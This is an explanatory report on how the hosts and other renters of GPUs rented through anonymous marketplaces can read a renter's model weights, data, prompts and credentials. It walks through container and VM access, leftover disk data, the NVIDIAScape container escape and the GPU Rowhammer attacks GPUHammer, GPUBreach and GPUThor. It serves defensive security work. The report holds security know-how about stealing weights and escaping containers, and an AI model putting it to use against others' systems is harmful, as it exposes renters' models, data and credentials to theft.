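# Confidentiality of model weights and data on GPUs rented from anonymous hosts

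## Who is involved when you rent a GPU from a stranger?

A GPU marketplace is an online platform where people and companies rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. In each rental, the host owns or operates the machine, the renter runs a job on it, and the marketplace lists the machine, starts the job and handles payment. Vast.ai, a marketplace that documents the whole process publicly, writes in its *General FAQ* that its software "allows anyone to easily become a host", and claims to cut the cost of cloud GPUs by a factor of three to five. Part of the saving comes from consumer graphics cards, which do the same work for much less money than data-center cards.

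In exchange, renters put their programs and data on a computer that someone else administers, and they usually do not learn who.

### One rental, from listing to shutdown

Vast.ai's recruiting page for hosts, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, addresses data centers, "GPU farms" with five or more servers, and "homelabs" with one to four, where a server can be a single workstation. A new host opens an account, passes an identity check, accepts the hosting agreement, installs Vast.ai's client software and sets a price. The host also installs the operating system and graphics drivers, so everything the renter runs depends on software that the host chose and can change. The host keeps root access, which is full administrative control of the operating system, and can therefore read most of what an ordinary job leaves on the machine.

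The renter begins with a search. In *CLI Hello World*, Vast.ai's walkthrough for new customers, the example query is for one RTX 4090 (an Nvidia gaming card) on a "verified" machine, sorted by performance per dollar. The offers list hardware, price, location and a reliability score, but not the host's name. When Nanos, Nishball and Patel rented a test machine for *Vast.ai*, their review for the ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds, they knew it was in Czechia but had to look up its internet address to guess at two companies that might be running it.

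Next the renter registers a key for SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote login, and chooses a container image. A container is a packaged program that runs separately from other programs but uses the host's operating system kernel, the core that controls memory, files and devices. The host's machine downloads the image, typically in one to five minutes, and starts it. The renter then logs in as "root", which gives administrator rights only inside the container, while the host remains administrator of the whole machine.

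Some hosts instead offer a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. A VM gives renters more freedom, such as running Windows or starting their own containers. Vast.ai's host documentation, *VMs*, describes VM support as optional and advises hosts with several data-center GPUs against it for now, because the required settings can slow communication between the cards. A VM separates the renter from the host's kernel, but the host still controls the software that simulates the computer.

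Once the container runs, the renter copies files into it from a personal computer, another rented machine or cloud storage. If the job uses an AI model, those files include the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The program reads the weights from disk into main memory, then copies them to GPU memory, the memory on the graphics card that holds weights and intermediate results during computation. The host's machine has therefore held the weights in three places before the model answers its first prompt. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft out of memory, explains that they stay unchanged in GPU memory for as long as the model serves requests.

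Many renters take a public model and train only a fine-tuned adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior. The usual low-rank method keeps the original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the adapted matrix is *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original's 16.8 million. The adapter does nothing without its base model, but anyone can download that model.

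When finished with a rental, the renter either stops or destroys the instance, which is Vast.ai's term for a running rental. According to Vast.ai's *Instances FAQ*, a stopped instance keeps its data on the host's disk and continues to incur storage charges. An instance also stops when its rental period ends, and its data remains until someone destroys the instance. Vast.ai says that destroying an instance permanently deletes everything, but the renter cannot inspect the disk to confirm this.

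Nothing in this sequence hides the job from the host. Encrypting the disk or the network connection isn't enough, because the data has to be readable in memory while the processor works on it, as the AI company Cohere notes in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses this gap with a hardware-protected area whose contents even the machine's own administrator should be unable to read. Running a job inside a TEE is called confidential computing.

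A renter also needs a way to tell a real TEE from an ordinary machine set up to look like one. The renter can do this through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about which chip, firmware and software are running, and the renter checks it before sending any secrets. The rental described above includes neither a TEE nor attestation.

### What a renter may want to keep secret

What is at stake depends on the job. A student who runs a public model on public text has close to nothing to lose. Other renters bring some or all of the following:

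- Code can contain the methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, put the value of such methods in numbers: between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who reads the code gets that advantage without doing the research.
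- Training data may include customer records, medical notes or text under license. The renter stays answerable for it. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* names the customer as "Controller", the term in European data protection law for the party that decides why and how personal data is processed.
- Prompts and outputs reveal what the renter, or the renter's own customers, are asking about. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a network that sends AI jobs to strangers' GPUs, and they accept that the owner of an ordinary machine can read the prompts. At first they would send outside machines only those jobs whose requester has explicitly agreed to this.
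- Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, open doors elsewhere. A stolen key to a cloud storage account can expose far more than the renter ever uploaded. Vast.ai tells customers in its *Security FAQ* not to store credentials in instances, though it places one there itself, a key with which the instance can stop its own rental.
- Weights, including adapters, are the finished product. Whoever copies them can run the model.

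Some of these losses are easier for the renter to repair than others. A renter can revoke a stolen key within minutes, and many prompts lose their value within weeks. Personal data is worse, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical record, but much of the harm falls on particular people and depends on what the thief does with the data. Stolen weights are the hardest loss to undo, because a copy does everything the original does and works indefinitely on any suitable hardware.

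*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organization RAND, is based on the imbalance between what it takes to make a leading model and what it takes to use a stolen copy. Making one takes computing power, data and research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a stolen copy takes computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. By RAND's count, leading models had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice.

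The report drew on interviews with 32 experts and gave the field a common vocabulary. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report describes 38 distinct ways to attack weights and five security levels. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, turned the highest security level into a standard for protecting AI data centers against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework from weights to research methods, which they consider harder to protect because the methods also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads.

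A model's size doesn't protect it from theft by the host of a rented machine, because the renter copies the file onto the host's disk. RAND, writing for AI companies that guard their own systems, expected the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes, to make theft easier to notice or prevent, because a thief would have to move all that data past the company's defenses. A model on a rented machine is also likely to be much smaller. One with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

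RAND's reasoning implies that guarding a copy of a model has no value once the developer has published it. The many renters who run public models therefore need to protect only their adapters, data and prompts.

### Who might take it

The host is the adversary to worry about most, because it has both root access and physical access to the hardware. Much research on cloud security assumes a less powerful attacker. Jain and colleagues, for example, trust the operating system and drivers of the machine that serves the model, and defend against people who reach its memory from outside. They concede that an attacker who controls the host's operating system can defeat any defense like theirs. A marketplace host has that control from the start because it installed the operating system.

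Other renters are also involved, because a machine with several GPUs can serve several customers at once, and each card goes to the next customer when the current one leaves. Vast.ai puts each customer in a separate container with its own files, processes and network, and without administrative rights over the machine. This separation protects renters from each other but not from the host.

The marketplace's client software runs on every host's machine and starts every job, and the marketplace also holds the renter's account. Vast.ai lets renters save environment variables in their account settings. Programs often read passwords from these variables, and a renter who saves passwords there gives them to the marketplace as well as to each host.

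Finally, an outsider who breaks into the host's machine can see whatever the host can see. This can happen even if the host is honest, and small hosts may be poorly protected. Vast.ai warns that individual hosts "may have less formal security measures" than large data centers, and every host must open network ports to the internet so renters can connect.

All four threaten confidentiality, which means that nobody else reads the renter's weights and data. A host can also violate correctness by running a smaller model than the renter paid for or making up the output. This report covers confidentiality and treats correctness as a separate problem, because fixing one does little to fix the other.

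Lin and Zhang's proposal shows why. They hold back each worker's pay for some days, re-run a random sample of jobs, and confiscate the pay of anyone whose answers do not match. Cheating does not pay as long as

*p* · *d* · (*B* + *E*) ≥ *g*

where *p* is the chance that an auditor re-runs the job, *d* the chance that the audit detects the cheating, *B* + *E* the deposit and unpaid earnings that the worker would lose, and *g* the gain from cheating. With a seven-day delay, a detection rate of 90% and a safety factor of two, about one re-run per worker every three days is enough. But a host who copies the weights and then runs the job properly returns the right answer. The audit finds nothing, *d* is zero, and no rate of auditing satisfies the condition. Lin and Zhang accordingly handle privacy by other means: sensitive jobs stay on trusted machines, and a confidential tier waits until TEEs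 and attestation mature.

### Why anonymity matters

When the host is a well-known cloud company, the renter has some non-technical protection. If the company's staff copied a customer's model, the customer could sue, auditors could examine the company's access records, and other customers could learn of it from the press. The company would probably lose far more than the model was worth. An unidentified individual with a workstation has no such business to lose, and the renter does not know whom to sue.

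Hosts are rarely completely anonymous. Vast.ai checks hosts' identities, and for its data-center partners it also documents ownership and source of funds. Renters see less. Nanos and colleagues note that renters can track a data center by its ID number but learn only which country it is in. A renter with proof of theft might get a court to make the marketplace name the host. Other platforms require less at the start. Aethir's *Connect Wallet and KYC* requires hosts to connect a cryptocurrency wallet before they add GPUs, but requires an identity check only before they withdraw earnings. Under those rules as written, a host willing to forgo the earnings to get renters' files could skip the check.

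Marketplaces forbid snooping. The *Supplier Hosting Agreement* of TensorDock, another GPU marketplace, bars hosts from accessing customer data without TensorDock's written consent and makes them liable for losses from a breach of confidentiality. Such a clause can be enforced only if someone notices the breach. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the renter cannot see the host's side of the machine. The first sign may be a suspiciously similar model on sale months later. By then, the renter may have used a dozen hosts and be unable to tell which one made the copy.

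Vast.ai counters in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that hosts have little incentive to look, because trust on the platform takes time to build, misuse would ruin a reputation, and finding valuable data among customers' files takes effort. It adds that it has gone six years without a major incident. The point about effort is fair for most rentals, which probably contain nothing worth stealing, but it is weaker for weights, which sit in large files in standard formats that a host can recognize at a glance. Reputation deters only hosts who expect to be found out, and the record would look just as clean if hosts had copied files without anyone noticing.

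Even a host who expects to be found out may have little to lose. Someone who rents out one card at, say, 40 cents an hour earns about $67 in a fully booked week, and a private model can easily be worth more than many months of that income.

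## What can the host read while a job runs and after it ends?

On an ordinary rented machine, the host can read everything the job can read, and some of it stays readable after the rental ends. *Pod Security*, the customer guidance from the GPU marketplace Lium, says that the host of a standard machine "can read a running pod's files, environment and memory". A pod is a rented container, and its "environment" is its environment variables. Lium's list of things never to put on such a machine includes proprietary model weights, database passwords and the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets.

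Lium tells its hosts in a setup guide, *Confidential Virtual Machine (CVM)*, that they have full access to rental containers and could copy out weights, code and keys. The network's rules forbid such copying, but the system's design still gives hosts the access.

### The path of the weights

The weights usually arrive over an encrypted connection such as SSH or HTTPS, so internet providers and anyone else along the route can't read them. However, the program that receives and decrypts the file runs on the host's machine. Some renters build the weights into the container image instead, but this doesn't protect the weights from the host, because the host's machine downloads and unpacks the image. If the image is private, the machine also needs a login for the online registry that stores it.

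The file is then stored on the host's disk, because a container's files are ordinary files in the host's file system. They are inside a directory that looks like a whole disk to programs in the container, but the host can open it like any other directory.

When the job starts, the program reads the weights into system memory. The host's kernel allocates this memory and tracks which part belongs to which program, so an administrator can use the kernel to read any of it. The kernel can also move parts of a program's memory to disk when memory runs short, so weights that the program decrypted only in memory can end up on the host's disk in readable form.

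The weights travel from system memory to the graphics card over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its cards, which ordinary machines do not encrypt. Jain and colleagues measured the traffic on a server whose link could carry 32 GB/s in each direction. It peaked at about 6 GB/s while the weights loaded and stayed low afterwards, because the GPU then works from its own memory. A thief can use the spare capacity to read GPU memory over the same link without interrupting the job. Jain and colleagues describe two similar earlier attacks. One reconstructed a neural network exactly from recorded PCIe traffic. The other copied GPU memory using a modified driver, and in a container rental the host supplies the driver.

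GPU memory holds the weights unencrypted for as long as the model is loaded. A language model produces each token by multiplying its weights with numbers derived from the prompt, and an ordinary GPU can't do this without the actual values. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, states more generally that running a model requires full access to its inputs, outputs and weights. The known exception is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered it too immature for AI at the necessary scale and speed.

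Researchers who design private AI services therefore assume that whoever runs an ordinary GPU can read everything on it. *SpliTEE* (2026) pairs an ordinary GPU with a TEE to keep users' prompts private. In its threat model, the server's operator can see everything sent to the GPU and everything the GPU computes.

GPU memory also contains the intermediate results for each conversation in progress, and the prompts and answers pass through system memory as plain text. Even a renter who serves a public model therefore exposes every customer's questions to the host.

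A raw copy of GPU memory has no labels, so a thief must first work out which bytes belong to which part of the model. Jain and colleagues did this with copies from a GPU running vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and reconstructed up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours. They assumed the thief knows the model's architecture and has one correct input-output pair to test against. A host would rarely need to do this, because the same weights are usually on the disk in a labeled file.

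A training job also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state that let a run resume after an interruption. Renters have good reason to save them often on cheap machines that may become unavailable at any time, so several copies can accumulate on the host's disk. A full checkpoint usually also includes the optimizer state, the running averages that the training method keeps for each weight. Anyone with both the weights and the optimizer state can continue training the model as well as use it.

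Logs are easier to overlook. Runpod, another marketplace, warns customers in *Keeping Data Secure* that a program can accidentally print a few training examples or a password into a log. Error messages carry a similar risk, since they often include the input that caused the failure.

If the renter uses HTTPS or SSH, results leave the machine encrypted, but the host can read them before they are encrypted because that happens on the same machine. The host also sees which addresses the job contacts, when, and how much data it sends. That can reveal the renter's storage provider or a business customer even if the contents stay hidden. If the renter runs a public service on the machine, the host could copy the private key stored there that proves the service's identity, then pose as the service to its users.

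### How long a copy takes

A model with *N* weights at *b* bytes each takes *N* · *b* / *r* seconds to copy at *r* bytes per second. A model with eight billion two-byte weights (16 GB) takes about 5 seconds to copy to a local disk that writes 3 GB/s. Sending it over a 1 Gbit/s line (0.125 GB/s) takes 128 seconds.

A model with 70 billion weights is 140 GB. A low-rank adapter is much smaller. One that adapts four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers at rank 16 has 16.8 million numbers and takes up 34 MB. The last column of the table is for a slow home connection that uploads at 20 Mbit/s.

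| What the host copies | Size | To a local disk at 3 GB/s | Out at 1 Gbit/s | Out at 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 16.8 million weights | 34 MB | 0.01 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Model, 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Model, 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 47 seconds | 19 minutes | 15.6 hours |

The local column matters most because a host does not have to send the model anywhere. It can keep the copy on its own disk and run it on the same GPU after the renter leaves. A slow connection therefore protects very little. A short rental doesn't help much either, because an hour is long enough to copy the 8-billion-weight model hundreds of times. The renter is also unlikely to notice, since five seconds of extra disk activity looks much like the normal load on a shared machine.

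The adapter is the smallest of the three and the most exposed. It may contain all of the renter's own work, and its size makes it quick to copy.

Running a job on many machines multiplies the exposure, because each machine normally gets a full copy of the model. Salad, a network that rents out other people's gaming GPUs when they are idle, recommends at least three replicas (parallel copies of a job) and describes an image-generation customer that requested 100 machines. If each of *n* hosts independently has a probability *q* of copying the model, the probability that at least one does so is

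1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Nobody knows *q*. If it were 1%, the renter's risk would be about 3% with three hosts and 63% with 100. Salad also moves a job to another GPU whenever a machine goes offline, so the number of owners who have held the model grows over time.

### Why containers and virtual machines do not keep the host out

Two features of the Linux kernel make containers possible. Namespaces determine what a program can see, including processes, files and network connections. Control groups limit how much processor time, memory and other resources it can use. When a program in a container requests a list of running processes, the kernel returns only those in that container. Namespaces also let two renters work on one machine without seeing each other's files, although the separation has weaknesses.

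Both features restrict programs inside the container. The host's administrator works outside it and can see the container's processes in the host's process list and its files in the host's file system. The administrator can also change the restrictions, since they are settings in the host's kernel.

Vast.ai's blog post *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* (2025) describes a container as an "isolated environment, separate from the host system and from other clients' containers". The claim about other clients is fair, but the host can look into the container, even though a program inside should be unable to get out. In an earlier version of *Pod Security*, Lium told customers that this access is "a fundamental property of how Linux containers work", not a bug.

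The Linux kernel's designers did not aim to protect a program from the machine's owner. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the kernel's documentation, Reshetova and Bilbao describe the traditional assumptions that the hardware, firmware and startup software are trustworthy, and that attacks come mainly from ordinary programs, with some from outsiders who reach the machine through a network or a device port. On a rented machine, the host may be the attacker, yet the kernel trusts the host by default.

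A VM gives the renter a separate kernel, so the host sees a block of memory and a disk image (a large file or partition that serves as the VM's disk) instead of the renter's individual files and processes. But the host can open an unencrypted disk image as easily as any other disk. Virtualization software also commonly has a function that pauses a VM and saves its entire memory to a file, which the host can use for maintenance or to steal data. Reshetova and Bilbao write that the host has traditionally had "unlimited access to guest data", the guest being the VM.

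The host also loads the VM's firmware, startup software and often its kernel, and runs the simulated disk and network card that carry its data. A renter who encrypts the disk from inside the VM may therefore be typing the passphrase into software that the host has altered. The host can also feed chosen values to the VM's random number generator, which can make newly generated encryption keys predictable. Reshetova and Bilbao include such a host among the threats that the kernel has to withstand.

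Adding protective software to the machine has the same problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a kernel module, an add-on to the kernel, that isolates one process from the rest. Someone who controls the kernel could load a second module to disable or bypass the first. Confidential VMs therefore rely on the processor to keep the host out.

Salad tries to catch intruders instead. Its software checks for signs that a host is opening folders or starting a command line inside the Linux environment where jobs run. If it finds any, it destroys the environment and blacklists the machine. This probably deters casual snooping, which may be most of what happens on a network of gaming PCs. It is weaker against a skilled host, who controls the computer the detector runs on and can copy the disk or memory from outside the environment without triggering it. The detector would also have to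 react within a hundredth of a second to protect the adapter in the table.

### What the usual precautions stop

Marketplaces recommend encryption more than anything else. Runpod encrypts everything on its servers with AES-256, a standard cipher, and suggests that customers with extremely sensitive data also encrypt it themselves before uploading. Runpod writes that in the wrong hands such data is "gibberish without your keys", which is true as long as the data stays in storage. Disk encryption protects it from someone who steals the drive or buys it second-hand. But once the machine is running and the disk is unlocked, the operating system decrypts files for every program with permission to read them, and the administrator has that permission. Lium notes that encrypted volumes "protect data at rest only, not a running pod".

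Encrypting the weights before upload does not keep them from the host of an ordinary machine. The GPU cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the job has to decrypt them there. Even if the renter keeps the key at home at first, it has to be on the machine at some moment before the model's first answer, and the decrypted weights have to be there from then on. The host already has the encrypted file, so copying either the key or the decrypted weights is enough to get the model. The key is much smaller, at 32 bytes for AES-256 compared with 16 billion bytes for the 8-billion-weight model. Decrypting one layer at a time avoids having the whole model in memory at once, but the host can still copy the key because the job needs it repeatedly.

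Many renters fetch the key at run time from a server they control. The image and the disk then contain no key, so a stranger who finds either one gets nothing useful. The server can also log every request and stop releasing the key when the rental ends. However, it has to recognize the job, usually by a token stored on the rented machine. The host can copy that token, or wait for the real job to fetch the key and then read it from memory. The server can prevent this by requiring attestation before it releases the key, but most rented machines lack the necessary hardware.

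Runpod recommends passing secrets as environment variables because they then "never sit in your code or image layers". This keeps them from colleagues and strangers who get hold of the code, but the host can still read the variables, as Lium tells its customers.

The renter can also obfuscate the code, scrambling it so that it still runs but is hard for a person to follow. This can be worth doing if the secret is the method, since a rival may need days or weeks to work out what the program does. It protects the weights much less, because a thief can copy the whole container and run it without understanding the code. If the program checks in with the renter's server before it starts, the thief has to remove that check, but software pirates have been removing such checks for decades.

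Jain and colleagues' system, CloakLM, obfuscates the weights themselves by loading the layers in random order and scattering the pieces around GPU memory. With vLLM's normal settings, more than 90% of the address ranges they examined were backed by adjacent blocks of physical memory. CloakLM reduced that to below 3%, and the researchers could no longer reconstruct even 64 MB of a model in the time it had previously taken them to reconstruct 11 GB. It did not measurably change the model's speed. But CloakLM is a serious defense only against someone who taps the hardware from outside. The software that runs the model needs a map of where the pieces are, and a host with control of the operating system can read that map or take the model file from disk.

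Encryption is still useful on a rented machine because it limits when the host can get at the files. A host with an unencrypted disk can look through old jobs weeks later, perhaps after reading about the renter in the news. If the renter encrypted the files and fetched the key at run time, the host has to act while the job is running, or to have saved the key or the memory during that time. This protects the files from a host who becomes curious only after the job ends, a later buyer of the drive, and an intruder who breaks in after the rental.

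### What stays on the disk afterwards

A stopped Vast.ai instance keeps its data on the host's disk until someone destroys the instance. Vast.ai promises in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* to destroy the data immediately after that. Runpod deletes a container's own storage at termination, which it says "leaves no trace". If the renter attached a volume, which is storage separate from the container's, Runpod keeps it until the renter deletes it.

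When an operating system deletes a file, it normally removes the record of where the file is and marks the space as free, but the contents stay on the drive until something else overwrites them. A renter who overwrites a file with zeros before leaving may still not erase it from a solid-state drive, because these drives tend to write new data to fresh cells and clean up the old ones later. Many drives erase freed space soon after the operating system reports it, but the renter can't check whether the host has this turned on.

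Other traces can remain outside the container's directory. The host's machine may keep the downloaded image so that the next start is faster. Logs, backups and any memory the kernel moved to disk may also survive. Deleting the original files doesn't remove any copy the host has already made.

Renters cannot count on having time to delete their files. Salad tells customers to expect interruptions "with no warning", and a renter cannot log in to a machine that has gone offline. Encrypting files from the start, with a key that is not stored on the disk, is therefore more reliable than deleting them at the end. If the machine goes offline partway through the job, its disk will hold mostly ciphertext.

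The vendor GPUFlow argues on its blog that the main risks of renting a GPU are data left on the disk, careless handling of credentials, unencrypted transfers and badly configured networks. It considers live monitoring of training data by hosts and the copying of GPU memory during a job less realistic and "frequently dramatized". This is plausible for the average host. It is less reassuring about weights, because a host who wants them can copy the file from the disk while the job runs, without monitoring anything, and this is no harder than finding the file's remains afterwards.

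### Credentials that lose their value

Precautions help more with credentials than with weights because renters can revoke stolen credentials. Lium currently advises renters of standard machines to fetch secrets at run time, use short-lived tokens with the narrowest possible permissions, and replace every secret after the rental. The earlier version of this advice was blunter and told renters to treat the machine as "fully compromised".

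Narrow permissions give the machine access only to what the job needs. The job can download a model using a pre-signed URL, a web address with built-in permission to fetch one particular file until a set time, instead of the password to the renter's storage account. A host who copies the URL can download only a file that is already on the host's disk. For saving checkpoints, the renter can issue a token that lets the job add new files but not read, list or replace existing ones. A host who stole that token could fill the storage with junk but could not read the results of earlier jobs.

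Some credentials should never reach the machine. To log in by SSH, the renter needs only the public half of a key pair on the rented computer, and the private half can stay on their own. Copying the private half over, perhaps to reach a second server from the first, lets the host log in to every system that accepts the key. Exposing the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet is worse, because whoever has it can move the money, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. Lium also suggests splitting the job so that the rented machine does only the GPU work and the part that holds the credentials runs elsewhere.

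A renter who leaves on one machine a marketplace key that can reach containers, for example so that a script can shut the rental down when training finishes, may also give that host a way to reach the renter's jobs on other machines. Runpod lets customers restrict a key to certain functions but not to individual containers, and it advises them to treat any key that can reach containers as if it gave access to the whole account.

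If secrets are replaced only when a rental ends, a token stolen in the first minute of a 30-day training run works for the whole 30 days unless it expires sooner. A token that lasts an hour limits the damage, but the job needs a new one every hour. If the job obtains them with a permanent password stored on the machine, the host can copy the password and request tokens too. It is safer for the renter's own computer to send each new token to the job, because the renter can then cut off access at any time by sending no more.

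## What can other renters of the same machine read?

Renters should not be able to read each other's weights or data, and on a well-maintained machine they usually can't. When the separation between them fails badly, another renter gains root access to the machine and can read everything the host can. All the attacks below run as ordinary software inside a rental, so the attacker needs an account and a few dollars but no physical access.

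### How renters share a machine

On a machine with several GPUs, each renter can have a whole GPU but still shares the processor, main memory, disk and kernel with other renters. Vast.ai works this way. On its overview page, *What Are Instances?*, it promises "exclusive GPU access (never shared between users)" and a proportional share of the processor, memory and storage.

On a homelab machine with a single GPU, nobody has neighbors, but everyone except the first customer has predecessors on the same card.

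A host can also divide one card among several renters at once. The simplest way is to let their programs take turns or run side by side while the driver keeps their memory separate. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) separates renters more strictly by splitting the card itself into partitions, each with its own computing units and memory. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* gives a maximum of seven partitions per card and describes this as "hardware isolation between the workloads". MIG is available on data-center cards such as the A100 and H100 but not on gaming cards.

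Peer-to-peer marketplaces usually rent each whole GPU to one customer at a time. Other current renters of the same machine are therefore typically using different GPUs, which rules out some of the attacks below but not the worst ones.

### Data left behind in GPU memory

Each computing unit in a GPU has a small, fast scratch memory, separate from the GPU's main memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that GPUs from several manufacturers did not clear this scratch memory between one program and the next. They wrote a "listener" program that copied whatever it found there. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer gaming card, has 84 computing units with 64 KB of scratch memory each, so every reading yielded about 5.5 MB. The listener collected 181 MB during a single query to a model with seven billion weights.

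That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer to another user, even when the attacker and the victim were in separate containers. The attacker first worked out which public model the victim was running. The attacker then looked for the inputs to the model's last layer, which are few enough to fit in the scratch memory, and repeated that layer's calculation with the public weights.

The attack threatened conversations more than weights. The attacker needed to have the model already, and the last layer's weights were too large to steal in full this way. Both users also had to be on the same card at the same time. Someone who rents an affected card afterwards could find at most 5.5 MB left over from the last computation.

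By February 2024, Imagination had released a fix, Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Apple had fixed its newest chips but apparently not the M2 MacBook Air. AMD was still investigating. Nvidia, which makes most of the cards on GPU marketplaces, confirmed its products were unaffected. Earlier research had found similar leaks on Nvidia cards, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect the company had already learned from that work.

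### Escapes from the container

A container cannot use a GPU on its own, because the driver belongs to the host's operating system. Each time a container starts, a program from Nvidia's Container Toolkit runs with root access on the host and connects the container to the GPU.

In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz revealed a flaw in this step. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit's program inherited settings from the container image, and a malicious image could use them to make the program load the attacker's code and run it as root on the host. Wiz was most concerned about services that let customers bring their own images, as GPU marketplaces do.

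The flaw was in software, so a gaming PC with the toolkit installed was as exposed as a server, regardless of its graphics card. It affected every version up to 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one configuration. Version 1.17.8 fixed it. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official vulnerability record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation as of July 18, only three days after Nvidia announced the flaw.

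Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before. Wiz's researchers conclude that "containers are not a strong security barrier" and recommend at least one stronger layer, such as a VM. An attacker who escapes a container inside a VM reaches only the VM's kernel and still has to break out of the VM.

An escape is the most serious failure because it gives one renter the host's powers over the whole machine. Having a separate GPU does not protect the other renters, and files from stopped instances are exposed too.

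The intruder can also leave malicious software behind, such as an altered driver that copies each new model as it loads. Weeks after leaving, the intruder could then steal weights from a later renter who has the whole machine to themselves, without the host knowing. Fear of losing future earnings may restrain a host, but it does little to deter a customer who has paid for a few hours under a throwaway account.

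### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. If a program accesses the same rows quickly enough, it disturbs the charge in neighboring rows and can flip bits there between 0 and 1. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to. Researchers have known of it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

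*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first bit-flipping attack on an Nvidia graphics card. The attack altered another user's model and reduced the model's accuracy by up to 80%. It damages the model but does not reveal the weights.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same weakness to read data. A GPU's page tables record which physical memory each program may use, and they are stored in the same memory as everything else. The researchers flipped bits in their own program's page table to gain control of it, which let them read and write anywhere in the card's memory. They extracted a language model's weights and another program's secret encryption keys.

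Reading a victim's GPU memory directly requires sharing a card, but an attacker can also go through the card's driver, which runs inside the host's kernel and constantly exchanges messages with the card. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the card without checking them, and a forged message gave them root access to the host. An attacker with one card can therefore reach renters on all the machine's other cards.

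Enabling the IOMMU and error-correcting code (ECC) makes these attacks harder. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, so a compromised card can't read main memory at will. GPUBreach bypasses it by sending forged messages through memory that the card is allowed to use. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the card can repair small errors, and it blocked all the GPU attacks published before August 2026.

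*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC as well. On the affected cards, ECC appears to repair one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. GPUThor concentrated much more of its activity on the rows next to the target than earlier attacks had, and produced up to 377,552 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that density, several flips occasionally land in the same 16 bytes. Three can cause ECC to "repair" the wrong bit and let the program continue. If there are only two, the card detects the error but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, and the attack can finish in less than one millisecond.

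The weak cells differ from card to card, so the attacker has to find them first. On the researchers' RTX A6000, finding them took about four days, and gaining control of memory then took less than two minutes. Four days' rental at 40 cents an hour would cost about $38.

The table compares the published attacks. GDDRHammer and GeForge come from two other teams, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes both.

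| Attack | Cards attacked | Works with ECC on? | Works with IOMMU on? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | No | Not relevant | Damaged model |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | No | No | Root on the host |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | No | Yes | All GPU memory, then root on the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Yes, shown on the A6000 | Only with a triple flip | Root on the host |

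The RTX 3060 is a common gaming card, so this threat reaches consumer hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that one team tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6, a widely used type of graphics memory, and found most vulnerable. Cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory withstood the attack. Lin and colleagues also got no bit flips from the RTX 4090 or from several data-center cards, including the L4, L40 and A30. They caution that other access patterns might work on those cards.

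The weakness is in the memory chips, so no software update removes it. In its August 2026 guidance, Nvidia recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, watching for memory errors, and using data-center products where security matters more, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026), the GPUThor team planned to release its code on November 15, 2026, which would make the attack much easier to copy.

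A VM should help here too. If the VM has a whole card to itself, the card's driver runs inside the VM, so an attacker who corrupts the driver gains root only in a VM they already control.

### Spying across partitions

MIG partitions keep each renter's memory separate but still share some parts of the card and its driver. A renter can sometimes learn about another renter's activity by measuring how busy a shared part is. This kind of leak is called a side channel. Earlier studies found side channels in an address-lookup cache that all partitions used and, under some conditions, between cache partitions.

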